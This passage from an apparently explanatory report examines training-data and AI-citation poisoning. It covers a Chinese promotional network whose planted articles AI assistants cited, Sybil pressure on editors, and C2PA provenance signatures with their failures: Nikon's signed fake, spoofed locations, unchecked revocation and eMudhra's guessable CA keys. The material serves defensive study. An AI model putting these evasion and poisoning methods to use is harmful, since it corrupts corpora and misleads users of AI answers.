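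In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured one commercial network in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company, noted which accounts published them, and searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared copied titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They found 3,755 accounts on three platforms. The 1,985 accounts they analyzed had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles.

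On Bilibili, a video and article platform, these accounts had a median of nine followers. AI assistants cited them even though they had earned hardly any trust from readers. As in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the platform's reputation seems to have mattered more than the account's.

Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants for buying advice and traced the pages the assistants cited. At least 4.5% of those pages came from accounts in the network. The share rises to 20% if one also counts copies on other sites and every page that names the client, some of which will be genuine coverage. The researchers chose questions that the network was trying to influence, so neither figure applies to AI citations in general.

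The effect on the answers is harder to establish, because Tang and colleagues did not measure how often the assistants named the network's clients before the campaigns began. Eight of the assistants named these clients in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for leading brands outside the network, but they may have named some of the clients because those clients were already popular.

When asked three times to rank road bike makers, Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, twice described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens", with a client of the network as king. Articles from 107 Bilibili accounts had used this odd phrase in their titles, and 51 of the 98 pages Wenxin cited had the phrase or the brand in their titles. This example is more persuasive because the phrase worked much like the planted details in a controlled test.

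The signs that exposed the network resemble those Renren used to catch Sybils, since they depend on how accounts behave rather than on the content of any single article. An annotator checked 72 accounts by hand and found that the rule was right about 92% of those it had accepted. The rule could become less accurate once vendors know about it, because they can easily rewrite titles and spread posts over several days.

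### Text that a person must approve

On most of these platforms, nobody had to approve the planted text. An editor who decides what to accept should be a stronger barrier, but established news outlets have linked to Pravda articles, which suggests that editors don't always check where a text comes from.

Fake identities could also help an attacker get past an editor. For example, an attacker might invent several journalists and submit articles under their names to small news outlets. If a corpus builder trusts those outlets, each fake journalist's article they publish is an attack edge, and the attacker doesn't need a website or a link to one. To estimate how much effort this would take, a researcher would need to know how many submissions the outlets reject, just as the Facebook socialbot study recorded how many friend requests people accepted.

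An attacker could also use Sybils to pressure the people who decide whether to accept content. Developers train models on public code, and a software project's maintainer might reject a change from one stranger but accept it after several apparently independent users ask for it. SybilLimit's theorem takes the number of attack edges as given, so its guarantee weakens if Sybils can help the attacker gain more.

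## Signed records of where data came from

Editors, search engines and crawlers usually have to infer who is behind a text. A signed record gives a developer direct evidence of where an item came from, so the developer doesn't have to rely on links, votes or search rank.

### Hashes, signatures and approved issuers

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called its hash. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice construct another file with the same hash. Anyone who has the original file's hash can therefore tell whether a copy is identical to the original, but not who made the file.

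A digital signature ties the hash to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature that passes a check with the public key. If a news agency signs an article's hash and an attacker then changes a word, the article no longer matches the signed hash, and the attacker can't sign the new hash without the agency's private key.

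The reader still needs to know that the key belongs to the agency, because an attacker can create a key in a fraction of a second and put the agency's name on it. Certificate authorities, or issuers, check applicants and sign certificates that link a public key to a name. Software accepts a certificate if it leads back to an issuer on an approved list, as browsers do when they check websites. The approved issuers act as trusted seeds, since everything else depends on their honesty and competence.

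### A photograph's path into a corpus

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes a standard for attaching signed records of origin to files. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard, and the picture ends up in a training corpus.

| Step | What a successful check proves |
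|---|---|
| The camera signs the picture's hash and a record of when and how it took the picture | Somebody used that camera's key to sign this picture and these statements |
| A timestamp service signs a hash together with the time | The hash existed by that time |
| An editor crops the picture, and the editing program signs a new record that refers to the original | The program recorded the original as its source |
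| A crawler downloads the picture and checks its record | Nobody has changed the signed parts since the crop, and an approved issuer certified the key |
| A curator lists the picture's web address and hash in a dataset | A later download is identical to the curator's copy |
| A developer shrinks the picture for training and signs the result | The training copy is still the one the developer made |

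These checks don't prove that the street was flooded, because the photographer could have taken a picture of a screen or given a false location. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the content is true.

The camera's hash covers the exact bytes of the file, so shrinking or converting the picture breaks the match even if the picture looks the same. C2PA also allows looser links, such as watermarks or fingerprints that tolerate small changes. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns that an attacker may be able to create a different picture that matches the same fingerprint. A developer who wants the exact match must check each record before processing the file and then sign the processed version.

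Anyone can also delete the record, and C2PA does not prevent this. A missing record is weak evidence of tampering, since most files never had one. C2PA extended its records to plain text documents only in version 2.3, released in January 2026, so a developer who rejected all unsigned text would have very little left to train on.

### Who can sign a C2PA record

C2PA's official list of issuers dates from version 2.0 of the standard, in January 2024 (C2PA, 2025), but validators, the programs that check records, long relied on an unofficial interim list. The coalition froze the interim list on January 1, 2026. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, validators may still use it, and the Verify tool still does.

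The maker of a camera or program has to join a conformance program, which opened in June 2025, to get a certificate from an issuer on the official list. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes what applicants submit, including how their product generates and stores keys. The product's certificate states one of two assurance levels, which indicate how confident a user can be that the product signs only what it should.

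Sources disagree about how much checking this involves. C2PA refers to a "conformance and security evaluation", but Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that applicants in the initial phase only had to declare that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and the organizers wanted to start quickly. In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues still described certification as largely self-reported, with no examination of how a product works or of its source code.

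What the certificate identifies matters even more for a provenance defense. Since version 2.0, C2PA has focused on the product that makes the record and the key that signs it, rather than on people or organizations. Creators can add a name or pseudonym or remain anonymous, so ten pictures signed by ten cameras may come from one photographer.

IPTC, a standards body for the news media, keeps a separate list of certificates belonging to news publishers, such as Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. This list is closer to what a corpus developer needs, but somebody has to decide which publishers belong on it, and a corpus limited to those publishers would leave out nearly all of the web.

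### Dataset hashes and the 2025 government guidance

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*. They recommend keeping a signed log in which users can add entries but not remove them. They also recommend that whoever changes a dataset sign the change, and that developers stop a training run if the database fails its certificate check.

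The agencies give different advice for different kinds of data, and each piece of advice leaves something to judgment:

| Data | Recommendation | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of web addresses, such as LAION-2B | Curators publish a hash of every item, and users discard downloads that don't match | Whether the original item was sound |
| Snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia | Copy pages in random order, or hold edits for review | Whether an edit is malicious |
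| Web crawls | Rely on agreement among many websites | Whether the websites are independent |
| Datasets and models from other suppliers | Ask for a formal certification that they contain no known compromised data | How hard the supplier looked |

Hashes work well against content swapped after indexing, because a user can detect a swapped image without knowing who owns the website. However, the check also discards images with harmless changes, such as compression by a site owner, so the usable part of a dataset shrinks over time. Hashes also can't detect poison that was already there when the curator made the list.

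A web crawl has no earlier, approved version to hash. The agencies describe choosing which domains to trust as "ad-hoc and insufficient", although they also tell developers to use authoritative sources where possible. They suggest checks such as accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites.

This rule is open to a Sybil attack. If a developer requires 50 websites and a domain costs $10, an attacker can meet the requirement for $500. The Pravda network already had more than enough sites. The rule would also exclude accurate information that only one specialist site publishes. If an organization can't examine the data properly, the agencies advise it not to use web crawls until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists.

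The agencies also recommend adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. Experiments that Souly and colleagues published later that year suggest that this does little against a simple backdoor. Adding clean data may still help against poison whose effect depends on its share of the data, as in *Phantom Transfer*.

### Nikon's signed fake

Nikon (2025) introduced signed records for its Z6III camera on August 27, 2025. Eight days later, the company confirmed a flaw. The photographer Adam Horshack had used the camera's multiple exposure mode to obtain a valid record for a picture taken with an uncertified camera. He then got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airplane.

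Horshack got the camera to sign an image that its sensor had not captured, without breaking the cryptography or stealing the key. The false record therefore carried a valid signature. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon suspended the service and told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Honest photographers also lost their proof of provenance, because their records had the same kind of signature as the fakes.

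Revoking (invalidating) a certificate works only if validators check for revocations, and by default the available tools did not. When Horshack turned the check on, the fake failed validation. Golaszewski and colleagues report that Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

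The standard made this check optional to protect privacy, since asking an issuer about a certificate can reveal what somebody is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that validators could instead download lists of revoked certificates, which the standard forbids. They found other weaknesses:

- The signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace the timestamp unnoticed.
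- Cameras may leave some details unsigned. The researchers changed the location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location.
- Records can stop working. A picture from an Arizona government pilot project passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

Version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. These are faults in how C2PA uses signatures, and a stricter standard could fix many of them. It's harder to ensure that a device in an attacker's hands signs only what it should. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated image whose valid record identified it as a photograph from a camera app certified at C2PA's highest assurance level.

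### Guessable keys at an issuer

An approved issuer can fail as well. On October 17, 2026, a security researcher reported that anyone could work out eight private keys belonging to the certificate authority eMudhra. A key of this type should be a random number with about 10¹¹⁵ possible values, but all eight were below 256. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) describes recovering all eight on a laptop in less than a second. The certificates had passed every structural check since April 2025.

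Six of the keys were for issuing website certificates and two were for certifying software. Someone with the first six could create certificates that appear valid for any website, according to Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs*. Chrome and Firefox blocked the issuers within hours of the report, and Apple began blocking them two days later. Chrome requires website certificates to appear in public logs, and the logs contained none from these issuers, so attackers probably hadn't used the keys against Chrome users. The logs are weaker evidence that attackers hadn't targeted users of programs such as curl, Python and git, which by default check neither the logs nor whether a certificate has been revoked.

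Developers often use such programs to download datasets. An attacker who had a forged certificate and could intercept a developer's connection could have replaced a file in transit. Checking the file against a published hash would have exposed the change, unless the developer fetched the hash over a connection the attacker also controlled. There is no report of such an attack, and the eMudhra certificates were not for C2PA records. But C2PA uses the same kind of hierarchy, so one careless issuer can undermine every record that depends on its certificates.

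### Weaknesses in the cryptography itself

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so any effect on provenance signatures is unknown. They reported no immediate threat to the public and recommended moving faster to the new US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, which don't have these weaknesses. The 2025 guidance already recommended quantum-resistant signatures for training data.

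New signature schemes can have weaknesses too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an AI-discovered attack on HAWK, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though the attack affected no system in use.

If a signature method used in provenance records failed, both old and new files would be at risk, because an attacker could forge a record and backdate it to 2025. A timestamp would help only if the timestamp service had used a method that was still secure. An archive could protect itself by storing hashes of its signed records somewhere safe before the failure. Any record without a stored hash would then be suspect.

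### Strengths and limits compared with graph defenses

Signatures don't rely on the two assumptions that failed in social networks, that honest sources form a fast-mixing graph and that attackers have few links. A small medical journal with few incoming links can prove that it published an article as easily as a large newspaper can, provided it can get a certificate. An attacker who creates a million websites and gets links to all of them still can't sign as the newspaper without its key.

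Signatures also help with cleanup. If a developer finds poisoned data signed with a particular key, a program can find and remove everything else signed with that key.

These strengths matter most when an attacker alters data or impersonates a source. Many of the attackers observed so far did neither. The Pravda sites could sign all their articles under their own names, and so could a marketing firm that promotes an invented company. If a newspaper signed a whole page, its signature would also cover the comments, including a poisoned one. A signed Wikipedia snapshot would include any malicious edit present when the snapshot was taken. Both signatures would be valid, and the attack edge in each case is the publisher's decision to let strangers contribute.

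Signatures also can't show that two signers are independent. If a developer partitioned training data by signing key instead of by domain, an attacker who could buy certificates as easily as domains would gain just as many votes.

Douceur showed that only a trusted authority can fully prevent Sybil attacks. To do so, the authority must give each entity only one identity. C2PA's issuers are trusted authorities, but they certify products and don't limit how many cameras a person can own. A stricter issuer would have to investigate who controls each applicant, and errors or corruption in that process would be as damaging as eMudhra's weak keys.

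It would also have more power over who gets heard. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA's analysis of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech. A dissident who can't safely identify themselves to an issuer might be unable to get a text into a corpus that requires signatures.

### One credential per person

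Personhood credentials are meant to make identities scarce without requiring people to reveal their names. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, for example by meeting them or examining a passport, and then gives them one. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing who they are. In a typical design, the holder gets a different pseudonym on each website but keeps the same one within a site. A site can therefore refuse a second account from the same person, but two sites can't tell that their accounts belong to the same person.

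Such a rule would have limited the restaurant owner who registered thirty extra accounts to one vote. It could also have hindered the Chinese marketing network that Tang and colleagues measured, because the operators would have had to recruit a person for almost every account on a platform.

They might be able to do that cheaply. If people rented out their credentials for $20 each, a credential would cost only twice as much as a $10 domain. The defense would then depend on the price of borrowed identities, which researchers would have to measure, as they measured how readily Facebook users accept friend requests from strangers. A website can also weaken the limit by accepting credentials from several issuers. If ten issuers don't compare their records, one person can get ten credentials. A single worldwide issuer would prevent this, but the SybilGuard paper doubted that users everywhere would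 trust such an authority.

A platform can require a credential before somebody posts, but a crawler that collects pages from an ordinary website has no credential to check. A developer would also need to limit how much text each credential holder can contribute. Even then, a company with fifty employees could have each of them publish the same false claim under their own valid credential.
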